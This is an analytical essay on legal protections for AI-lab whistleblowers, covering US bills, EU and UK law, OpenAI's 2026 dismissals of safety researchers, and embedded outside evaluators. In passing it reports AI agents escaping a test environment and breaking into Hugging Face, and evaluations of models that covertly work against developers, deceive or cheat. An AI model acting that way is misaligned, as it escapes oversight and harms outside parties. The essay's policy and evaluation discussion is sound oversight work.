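In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, proposed almost the same protections in an amendment to the defence authorisation bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment, number 6115, the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They credit it with adding coverage of contractors and meaningful remedies, but S. 1792 already had both. If the amendment also keeps the words "failure to appropriately respond", it has the same weakness on accepted dangers.

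The other proposal from that month, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), looks weaker. It is a U.S. House discussion draft from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. It copies the recipients, remedies and ban on waivers from S. 1792 almost word for word. But it defines an AI violation only as a violation of federal law, and it omits both the clause about dangers and the category of security vulnerabilities, which were in the House bill Obernolte had sponsored.

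Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the lack of effective whistleblower protection "a serious defect". Bullock pointed out that California already protects reports of violations, so a federal version would add little for most employees of frontier developers. Representative Trahan's office had signalled it might be willing to change the section. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, published by Trahan's office, supports Bullock's reading by describing the section as covering reports of "a violation of federal AI law".

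However, the draft arguably covers more than its summary suggests. Besides AI violations, it protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, one of which includes the words "substantial and specific danger". An employer would reply that those paragraphs apply only to people who work for the government. The tester could answer that government employees already have that protection, so the reference would be pointless unless it extended the same grounds to the AI industry. If a court agreed, the draft would protect finding A better than S. 1792 does, because the borrowed paragraph does not require a failure to respond. This reading would be risky to rely on because the sponsors describe their own draft differently, but a few extra words in the draft would settle the question.

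On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. The bill has no whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, finds this odd because the bill would set up a confidential channel, open to the public, for reporting incidents. Employees could use the channel, but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it.

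The FRONTIER Act would nevertheless give an official the power to act on the tester's warning, which has been missing so far. If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model for 45 days, and then for 90 more after a final order. In the version the U.S. House of Representatives received, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk with the same threshold as SB 53. Finding B would fall below that threshold. Finding A would exceed it, but the Secretary might not consider a 1 in 200 chance at an unknown date "imminent". The best arrangement for the tester would combine this power with the protection in S. 1792, but no single proposal contained both.

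| Proposal | A danger that breaks no law | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Referred to a Senate committee, May 2025 |
| Amendment 6115 | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Offered in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Probably not protected | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | No whistleblower section | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |

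Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but S. 1792 went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, so he could not schedule a committee vote on it. The defence bill moved further. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that committees in both chambers had approved versions by mid-June, but that on June 30 the House voted 224 to 198 against the rules for debating the bill. By July 10 neither chamber had passed its version.

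As of early December 2026, there were no reports that any of the four proposals had become law. The bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them.

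## The law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Employees in Europe already have whistleblower laws that apply to AI developers, while the bills in Congress are still pending. EU law protects reports of breaches, but the AI Act imposes a duty broad enough that an employee can sometimes describe a danger as a breach. British law, much like the laws of New York and Illinois, protects warnings that people are in danger even if nobody has broken a rule.

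### What counts as a breach

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that all 27 EU member states must write into national law. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety and public health. Anyone who learned of the breach through work can qualify, including contractors, job applicants and former staff.

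Under the directive, a breach can be an unlawful act or omission, or one that "defeat[s] the object or the purpose" of the rules. According to the directive's recitals (its introductory notes), the second kind means abusive practices that do not appear unlawful in formal terms. For example, if a rule requires a developer to test "the model", the company could test a weakened version, release the full one under the same name, and claim to have followed the rule. That would defeat the purpose of testing.

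The tester in the earlier example would have a weak case if they went further and argued that releasing a model with a 1 in 200 chance of causing a biological attack (finding A) defeats the AI Act's purpose of protecting health and safety. Under the EU court's case law, which the recitals refer to, abuse usually means an artificial arrangement designed to gain an advantage the rules were not meant to give. The tester's employer ran its tests honestly, and the AI Act also aims to support innovation.

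Employees need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the directive's scope, but they do not have to prove a breach. Reasonable suspicions count, an honest mistake does not remove protection, and the employee's motive is irrelevant. Employees can also report a future breach if it is "very likely to occur". This condition is easier to meet than it sounds when executives have already approved a release, because only the breach has to be very likely, not the attack.

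The directive also requires courts to presume retaliation once an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm. The employer must then prove that it had justified grounds for its actions.

### Article 87 and the dates of application

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. It took effect on August 2, 2026. A week earlier, the EU had amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment mainly gives businesses more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. It did not delay Article 87, according to the current timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

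| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 |
| Whistleblower protection under Article 87, and fines for providers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
| Main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 |
| Main rules for high-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

National law could still leave gaps. By April 2026 every member state had passed a whistleblower law, but Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) rated none of them fully compliant. If a country's law lists the EU rules it covers but not the AI Act, an employer could argue that the employee is unprotected. The employee could answer that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without a national law. That answer may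 well be right, but the employee might have to test it in court.

The directive's limitation to breaches has also drawn criticism. *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, found that many of the people consulted in five countries considered the directive's scope too narrow, particularly on social and workplace issues.

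### Presenting a danger as a breach

The tester has a stronger argument under Article 55 than from the purpose of the Act. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", in the words of Holistic AI's *Article 55*. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

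A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists further conditions: the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, for example through foreseeable harm to public health or safety, and be able to spread at scale. The definition has no minimum number of deaths. Finding A fits the definition reasonably well, since the danger comes from what an advanced model can do and the company will offer that model to millions of people.

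The tester could therefore report that the company is about to release a model without adequately mitigating a systemic risk, contrary to Article 55. In a guide published by the Future of Life Institute before Article 87 took effect, Koivula and Koch give a similar example of an employee who reports that a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

The company would reply that it assessed the risk, added safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Article 55 does not say how much risk may remain, and "mitigate" can mean reduce rather than eliminate. An official would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, but the tester would need only reasonable grounds for thinking they fell short to be protected from dismissal. Strong test results and an easy jailbreak would probably be enough, while just a feeling that 1 in 200 is too high might not be.

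The route is narrower for models a company uses only internally. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether risks that come only from internal use would qualify. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, but the company could argue that its duties apply only to models it puts on the market. An employee who warned that agents might escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, could face this argument.

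### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives the tester more specific standards to cite. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and to define in advance how much risk they will accept. They may proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Safeguards must also withstand attempts to get around them, including jailbreaking.

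Signatories must include a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment, such as tests that don't reveal everything a model can do. Suppose a company accepts up to a 1 in 100 chance of a biological attack. Finding A, at 1 in 200, is within that limit. But if the company's past assessments had understated risks by a factor of four, a matching margin would raise the figure to 1 in 50, which is over the limit. These numbers are hypothetical, and companies may define their limits mainly by what a model can do. Still, a tester who found that the company had included no margin could point to a required step it had missed.

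If the company had set its limit at 1 in 20, finding A would pass even with the margin. The tester would then have to argue that the limit itself was too lenient. The Code sets no maximum for such limits, but it requires signatories to justify their criteria and to assess at least once a year whether they followed their framework and whether the framework is adequate. SB 53 has no such requirement to assess adequacy.

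When the European Union adopted the Omnibus, it noted that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company has complied with the Act. A company can follow the Code and still breach the Act, or comply with the Act without following the Code. Employees may find the Code most useful as evidence that their belief was reasonable, because independent experts drafted it and large developers agreed to it.

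On staff who raise concerns, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code lists examples of what would indicate one:

- staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk
- anonymous surveys find that they are comfortable raising concerns
- the company acts appropriately on internal reports
- the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year
- it does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true

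The last example fits the tester very well, since it refers to risks and does not mention breaches. But these are only indicators, and the Code joins them with "and/or", so a company that fired the tester could claim to have shown a healthy culture in other ways. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter acknowledged in a joint statement that legal protection for whistleblowers had gaps, and recommended that the EU's AI Office open its own channel.

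### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office, which supervises model providers for the European Commission, opened that channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can send reports and documents in any EU language, anonymously if they wish. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who sent the report. The inbox would be valuable for a report of finding A, because an official who doubted the 1 in 200 figure could ask how the tester had reached it.

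The Commission invites reports of "harmful practices or other violations". The word "other" suggests that the Commission regards harmful practices as violations too. An employee can describe a danger and let officials decide whether it involves a breach of the law, but mentioning Article 55 would be safer because the directive protects only reports of breaches.

eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the deadlines. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The tester would probably know before a release in three weeks' time that the report had reached the right office, but not whether the office would act. The directive sets similar deadlines for companies with at least 50 workers and for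 national authorities, which must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months.

Under the Act, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to add safeguards. It can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider that does not comply. California's Attorney General has no comparable mandate.

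Staff in San Francisco can also send reports to the AI Office, but the directive will seldom protect them because, as Koivula and Koch explain, EU law must govern the working relationship. California's general whistleblower law would not protect them for reporting breaches of EU rules, because it covers breaches of federal, state and local rules and does not mention European ones.

### Going public

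Unlike S. 1792 and SB 53, the directive protects some disclosures to the press. An employee may go public after reporting to an authority, with or without trying the company first, if nobody takes appropriate action within the deadline. Objective criteria determine whether the action was appropriate, so an employee cannot claim that the process failed merely because they dislike the answer. The 2024 Right to Warn letter did not say when other processes "have failed", a problem the directive largely resolves.

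An employee may also go straight to the public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may constitute an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". The directive's examples are an emergency and a risk of irreversible damage. The danger in Finding A may not be imminent, but a manifest danger is enough, and deaths are irreversible. The tester could argue that the test results made the danger plain, though the company would dispute that. The directive also protects direct publication where reporting to an authority carries a risk of retaliation or has little prospect of success.

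In all these cases, the employee must still be disclosing a breach. Employees may reveal trade secrets if they reasonably believe that doing so is necessary to expose the breach, but the law does not protect them for revealing superfluous information. For example, a newspaper would not need the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards to report that the safeguards are weak, so a tester who published the prompts could lose protection for that part of the disclosure.

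### British law needs no breach

In Great Britain the governing statute is the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. It matters to the AI industry because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Act protects workers who disclose information that, in their reasonable belief, tends to show one of several kinds of problem. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, and situations where the health or safety of any individual "is likely to be endangered". Danger to health or safety is a separate ground, so a worker who relies on it does not have to identify a broken rule. The danger can be in another country.

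The worker must really hold the belief, and it must be reasonable given what they know. In Babula v Waltham Forest College (2007), the Court of Appeal confirmed that a belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. The worker must also disclose some facts. A summary of the test results with the tester's estimate should be enough, but "This release is reckless" probably would not be.

Since 2013 the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this test to exclude purely private grievances about employment contracts. The test is not very demanding, and a warning that 200 people might die easily meets it. In Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed (2017), the Court of Appeal accepted that a manager could meet it by alleging that false accounts had reduced the bonuses of about 100 senior colleagues.

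The word "likely" is more of a problem. In Kraus v Penna, a case about a predicted breach of employment law, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" requires more than a possibility or a risk, and is closer to "more probable than not". An employer could argue that a 1 in 200 chance falls far short. But the test in the Act is whether people are likely to be endangered, and people can be in danger without coming to harm. A driver who speeds through a red light endangers pedestrians even if the road is usually clear. On this reading, the release would very probably endanger people, although it would probably not kill anyone. This reading seems better, but a tribunal might still hesitate if the chance were 1 in 2 million.

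### Which British body could hear the concern

Reporting to the employer is simplest, and the worker then only has to meet the tests above. For reports to outsiders, the Act lists "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, each covering particular subjects. A worker who reports to one of them must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the subjects it covers and that the information is substantially true.

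As of 2025 the list had no entry for the safety of AI models. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, would be the obvious recipient, but it was not listed, and the EU Code's drafters observed that it had no regulation to enforce. The Health and Safety Executive is listed for dangers to the public from people's work. In offices, however, the local council usually enforces health and safety law, and it is listed for the same subject. A tester in a London office could therefore have to report a concern about a biological weapons evaluation to council officials who normally inspect shops and restaurants.

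Workers can also approach the press or bodies that are not on the list, but the conditions are stricter. They must not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. They must also have raised the matter already, or reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, unless the problem is "exceptionally serious", as 200 deaths surely would be. Tribunals consider who received the information, so a confidential report to the AI Security Institute would be much easier to defend than a disclosure to a newspaper.

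The government could remove the doubt by adding the Institute to the list. A developer could also remove it for its own staff by authorising a procedure for reporting to the Institute, because the Act treats a report made under such a procedure as a report to the employer.

### Finding A in Dublin and in London

If the tester reaches finding A while working in Dublin, they can use the Article 55 argument but may not need it, because the directive lets member states protect more than the minimum. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 has a ground for dangers to health or safety that closely resembles the British one, and OpenAI's country appendix lists it for Irish staff (the appendix has no entry for the UK). A colleague in a member state that adopted only the minimum would have to rely on the first column of the table.

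| | EU minimum | Dublin | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the tester allege a breach? | Yes, such as inadequate mitigation under Article 55 | No | No |
| Separate public-interest test | No | No | Yes, but easily met |
| Official recipient | A national authority or the AI Office | The Protected Disclosures Commissioner, a regulator or the AI Office | No listed body for AI as of 2025 |
| Must the recipient reply? | Yes, normally within three months | Yes, normally within three months | The Act sets no deadline |

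When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not designated a regulator to receive disclosures about AI either. But the Protected Disclosures Commissioner accepts reports on any subject and passes them to a suitable body, so the tester would not have to work out which body to contact.

If the tester moves to London and finds the same problem in another model, they can safely tell their manager immediately, without citing a statute. S. 1792 might not protect that first report. But the Act does not require the manager to investigate or reply, and no British official can ask for the model's withdrawal, as the Commission can. If the company also sells the model in the EU, the tester could send the finding to the AI Office. The Office is not on the British list, so the tester would have to meet the stricter conditions for reports to other outsiders, and a British tribunal would hear any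 dismissal case.

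## OpenAI's dismissals of 2026 and reporting to outside evaluators

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on AI safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

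An outside evaluator such as METR seems well placed to receive staff judgments about risk, because it understands the evidence and has no release of its own to defend. The dispute over the dismissals is partly about how freely OpenAI's staff may talk to such evaluators.

### What each side says

OpenAI said its investigation confirmed that three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

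On October 8 the three published a four-page letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied dealing with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article about this on September 1. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and NPR also collected each person's X posts about OpenAI's stated reason for firing them.

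| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the company gave, by the employee's account | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Hugging Face investigation; contact for METR | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Hugging Face investigation; an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable | "Speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
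| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, and IT had not removed it when she asked |

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

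Nobody disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR, or that Wang opened the email. The two sides disagree about whether the three broke OpenAI's rules and whether OpenAI dismissed them for that reason. Proof of a breach would not by itself establish why they were dismissed, because an employee can break a rule and still lose their job for another reason.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. All three writers help AI whistleblowers, and their article opposes leaving companies to police themselves. They stress that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluators. The timing proves little, because OpenAI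 says it acted after a "thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*), which would presumably have started before the signing.

The article is more persuasive when it objects that OpenAI wants the public to take its word. A company may have fair reasons not to publish personnel files, such as privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. But Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, which it could do privately.

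The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or greatly reducing outside auditors' access. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced new agreements with four evaluators, including METR. The access was narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

### Why the cause of a dismissal is hard to prove

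OpenAI had already faced a similar dispute that year. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the company had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in January. She had objected to a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, and she called the accusation false. The company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Outsiders cannot tell whether her objection led to the dismissal.

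Because employment is usually at will, an employer may give no written reason for a dismissal that could be checked against the facts. The employee's concern may also leave little record. When an employee reports fraud, a compliance team usually opens a dated file. An employee who thinks a lawful product is dangerous often says so only in a meeting, and may later struggle to show that the person who ordered the dismissal knew of the concern.

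The timing of a dismissal is also weaker evidence of retaliation for safety staff than for most employees. Suppose an accountant reports one fraud in a ten-year career, and the company dismisses them at some point for an unrelated reason. The chance that the dismissal falls within three months after the report is about 1 in 40, so a dismissal in that period looks suspicious. A safety researcher may raise a concern every month as part of the job, and any dismissal would then come within three months after a concern, whatever the reason for it. The 90-day presumption of retaliation that Gitau and colleagues want in federal law would cover almost every dismissal of a safety researcher, unless Congress limited it to certain kinds of report.

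Motive is also harder to show. A company that has broken the law has an obvious reason to silence a witness, but a company whose disputed conduct is lawful can say, perhaps sincerely, that it welcomes the debate. According to the research leader's memo, OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. This is some evidence against a motive to retaliate, but a company can easily agree with general recommendations and still resent something specific that an employee told an evaluator.

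At OpenAI, the conversations alleged to be misconduct may also have been safety work. If Korbak told METR something that helped it understand the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI might call that a leak, while Korbak might call it part of his job. Deciding who was right would require knowing what OpenAI had authorised him to share. By contrast, if a company says it fired a whistleblower for false expense claims, a court can examine the expenses separately from the report.

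The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing. If 20 employees had opened an old mailbox by mistake and kept their jobs, Wang's account would look much stronger. OpenAI holds the records of any such cases, and a former employee can normally get them only through a lawsuit, which requires a legally recognised claim. SB 53 and the main federal bills protect reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

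The three also wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They are not neutral observers, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff since. The effect is plausible even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because employees who cannot tell which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal may avoid every conversation that could have been the cause.

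### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face breach, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. As an evaluator, Apollo stands to gain from this kind of work, but its argument is good, because someone who sees only the final model cannot check whether an alarm during training led anyone to stop the run.

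Evaluators embedded in a developer can see more. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its powers, because bank examiners represent a government that can order a bank to change.

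On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called employee-like access "a great idea" and said OpenAI would offer it too. Ten days later, the company published principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations.

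| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a further assessment of monitoring has preliminary agreement |
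| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour, and a run is one period of this training. Depending on the assessment, evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models. They can also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work.

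Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI instead presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, whose promise is much easier to keep, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that many safety researchers shared Mowshowitz's criticism.

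The assessments are also short. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. A six-week pilot may be a sensible way to test the security arrangements, and OpenAI calls this a first phase. But an employee who notices a danger after the pilot ends may no longer have an evaluator on site to tell.

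### If an employee brings them a concern

Suppose the tester in the earlier example works at OpenAI and wants an evaluator to look at finding A, the 1 in 200 chance of a biological attack. None of the four assessments seems to cover it. They concern models that misbehave and the systems for detecting misbehavior, mainly during training and internal use. Finding A, like finding B (the bombing risk), concerns a released model that does what a malicious customer asks. An engineer worried that agents could escape from a test environment would be much more likely to find an evaluator already working on the subject.

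The published terms for OpenAI's pilots provide for the discussions an assessment needs, but they do not give employees in general a way to bring concerns to an evaluator unprompted. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns does not protect such reports either. A tester whose job did not include talking to METR would therefore be taking a bigger risk than Korbak, whose job did.

At Anthropic, six METR staff with employee-like access will meet employees through their normal work and may hear about disagreements without anyone filing a report. However, Anthropic's clearest promise against retaliation covers reports of noncompliance with its safety framework, so an employee who told METR about finding A would be relying mostly on the company's goodwill.

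Even an evaluator who hears the concern may be unable to publish it. Apollo, in terms that Mowshowitz quotes, cannot publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that managers had ignored an alarm. Apollo could then

- look for the alarm in the monitoring records and report what it found there
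- ask OpenAI to attest that the engineer's account is accurate
- say publicly that OpenAI declined to attest, and explain how that limits its conclusions

This rule prevents an evaluator from publishing gossip, and a record of an alarm is better evidence than someone's memory of it. But the rule works best for facts that computers record. The tester's estimate of 1 in 200 is an opinion about evidence. Apollo could hardly confirm it independently without repeating much of the tester's analysis, and executives who had rejected it would be unlikely to attest to it.

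Asking OpenAI for an attestation could also expose the employee, because OpenAI has to know what it is attesting to, and few people may have known about the alarm.

OpenAI could reduce these risks by stating in writing which subjects staff may discuss with an evaluator without permission, and by promising not to punish anyone for doing so. A written list would also have helped with the dispute over Korbak, because it would have shown whether he had broken the rules. In Britain, authorising such a procedure could also give staff legal protection.

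### Expertise and independence without authority

An evaluator's main advantage is that it can consider whether an employee is right, which an investigator looking for a breach would not do. A good evaluator could examine the results, run more tests and say whether 1 in 20,000 was a better estimate than 1 in 200. If it agreed with the tester, executives would find it harder to dismiss the estimate as one employee's anxiety.

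The Hugging Face case shows that outsiders can add to what is known about an incident. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the breach. Their report, published in late August, revealed more about the scale of the attack and the agents' behaviour, according to NPR. They called their investigation "brief", so it may have missed things. It also took place after the harm, and the tester needs someone to investigate beforehand.

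An evaluator's independence depends partly on its other interests. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should make it easier to withstand a dispute with one developer. It would still need developers' permission for inside access. Goodfire's role looks less independent, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. But Goodfire reportedly turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for over $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence.

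The developer also chooses the evaluators, writes or negotiates their terms, agrees which systems they may see and decides whether to invite them back. An evaluator may worry that if it publishes an embarrassing report, a competitor will get the next contract. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial safeguard. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under, so readers can see some of the restrictions.

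Companies have legitimate reasons for some of these limits. If an evaluator keeps a copy of a dangerous test result, somebody could steal it. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Working on site, on the developer's own computers, reduces the risk of theft, but the developer then controls the building where the evaluators work.

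None of these evaluators can order a company to delay a release. An evaluator who agreed with the tester could tell the executives, who might listen, and could eventually publish a report that might embarrass them. But a report due in four months would often come out after the release. An evaluator could do more if its contract let it take urgent concerns straight to the board, which can delay a release. GovAI has similarly recommended a clear escalation procedure.

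### Third Opinion

An employee can also consult outside experts without involving an evaluator their employer chose. One way is through Third Opinion, AIWI's service for anonymous questions that reveal nothing confidential. AIWI looks for experts on the subject, and their answers help the employee decide whether the concern is worth taking further.

The tester could check part of the estimate this way. The last step in the earlier breakdown of finding A was a 1 in 20 chance that a group with useful help carries out the attack. That figure depends on general knowledge about how often such groups fail, so the tester could ask a biosecurity expert about it without mentioning the model. If the expert thought 1 in 200 was more realistic for this step, the overall chance would fall tenfold, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, and the tester might decide that the concern was weaker than it had seemed.

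The expert could not check the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, because that figure comes from confidential tests. The tester knows this part best, and an embedded evaluator could verify it. An expert who answers a general question may also be wrong about the particular case without realising it.

A supportive answer could still be useful in a legal dispute. Many of the laws that protect warnings about danger require a reasonable belief, and an employee who had consulted a specialist would find it easier to show that theirs was reasonable. Advice obtained after the report would be weaker evidence of what the employee believed when reporting.

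A question that describes an unreleased model too precisely could disclose information the employee is supposed to protect, and could reveal who sent it. The expert also gains no power to investigate or to speak to the company. If the answer confirms the tester's fears, the tester must still take finding A to a manager, a board or an official. The answer would strengthen the tester's argument, but it wouldn't make their protection any more certain.

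## Dissent procedures in nuclear regulation and spaceflight

An outside expert can tell the tester whether an estimate looks reasonable, but cannot make the company respond to it. Two US government agencies have procedures that require a response to a professional disagreement, even when nobody has broken a rule. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, can file a Differing Professional Opinion, and NASA engineers can raise a formal dissent.

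### The NRC's Differing Professional Opinion programme

A directive approved in July 2023 (NRC, 2023) governed the NRC's dissent programme until March 2026, when a faster version of the programme began. Almost any employee or contractor could file an opinion disagreeing with an established technical, legal or policy position of the agency. They did not have to allege a breach, and allegations of fraud or misconduct went to the agency's Inspector General. A companion procedure, non-concurrence, covered draft documents.

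Employees normally had to discuss the matter informally first. They could then use working time to fill in a form describing the agency's position, their own view, the consequences of rejecting that view and their proposed alternatives. The programme did not accept anonymous opinions, but a manager could submit an opinion on behalf of someone who wanted to stay unnamed.

| Step | Who was responsible | Target, in business days |
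|---|---|---|
| Screening | The programme manager and the head of the Office of Enforcement | 10 |
| Attempt at informal agreement | The programme manager, with the filer and the decision-maker | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | All of the above | 10 |
| Review and report | The panel | 75 |
| Written decision | The head of the office or region concerned, or a deputy | 30 |

The targets add up to 135 business days, or about six months.

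The panel normally had three members, one of them chosen from a list the filer could supply. No member was supposed to have authority over the filer or, as far as possible, to have helped form the disputed position. The panel first agreed on a written summary of the issues with the filer, which made it harder for the panel to answer a weaker version of the filer's argument. The panel was not supposed to consider the filer's qualifications or motives.

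The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *NRC's Decision Making* that a filer who can nominate only one of a panel's three members will never have a sympathetic majority. A panel controlled by the filer would not be credible, but the official who would decide the case helped choose the other two members.

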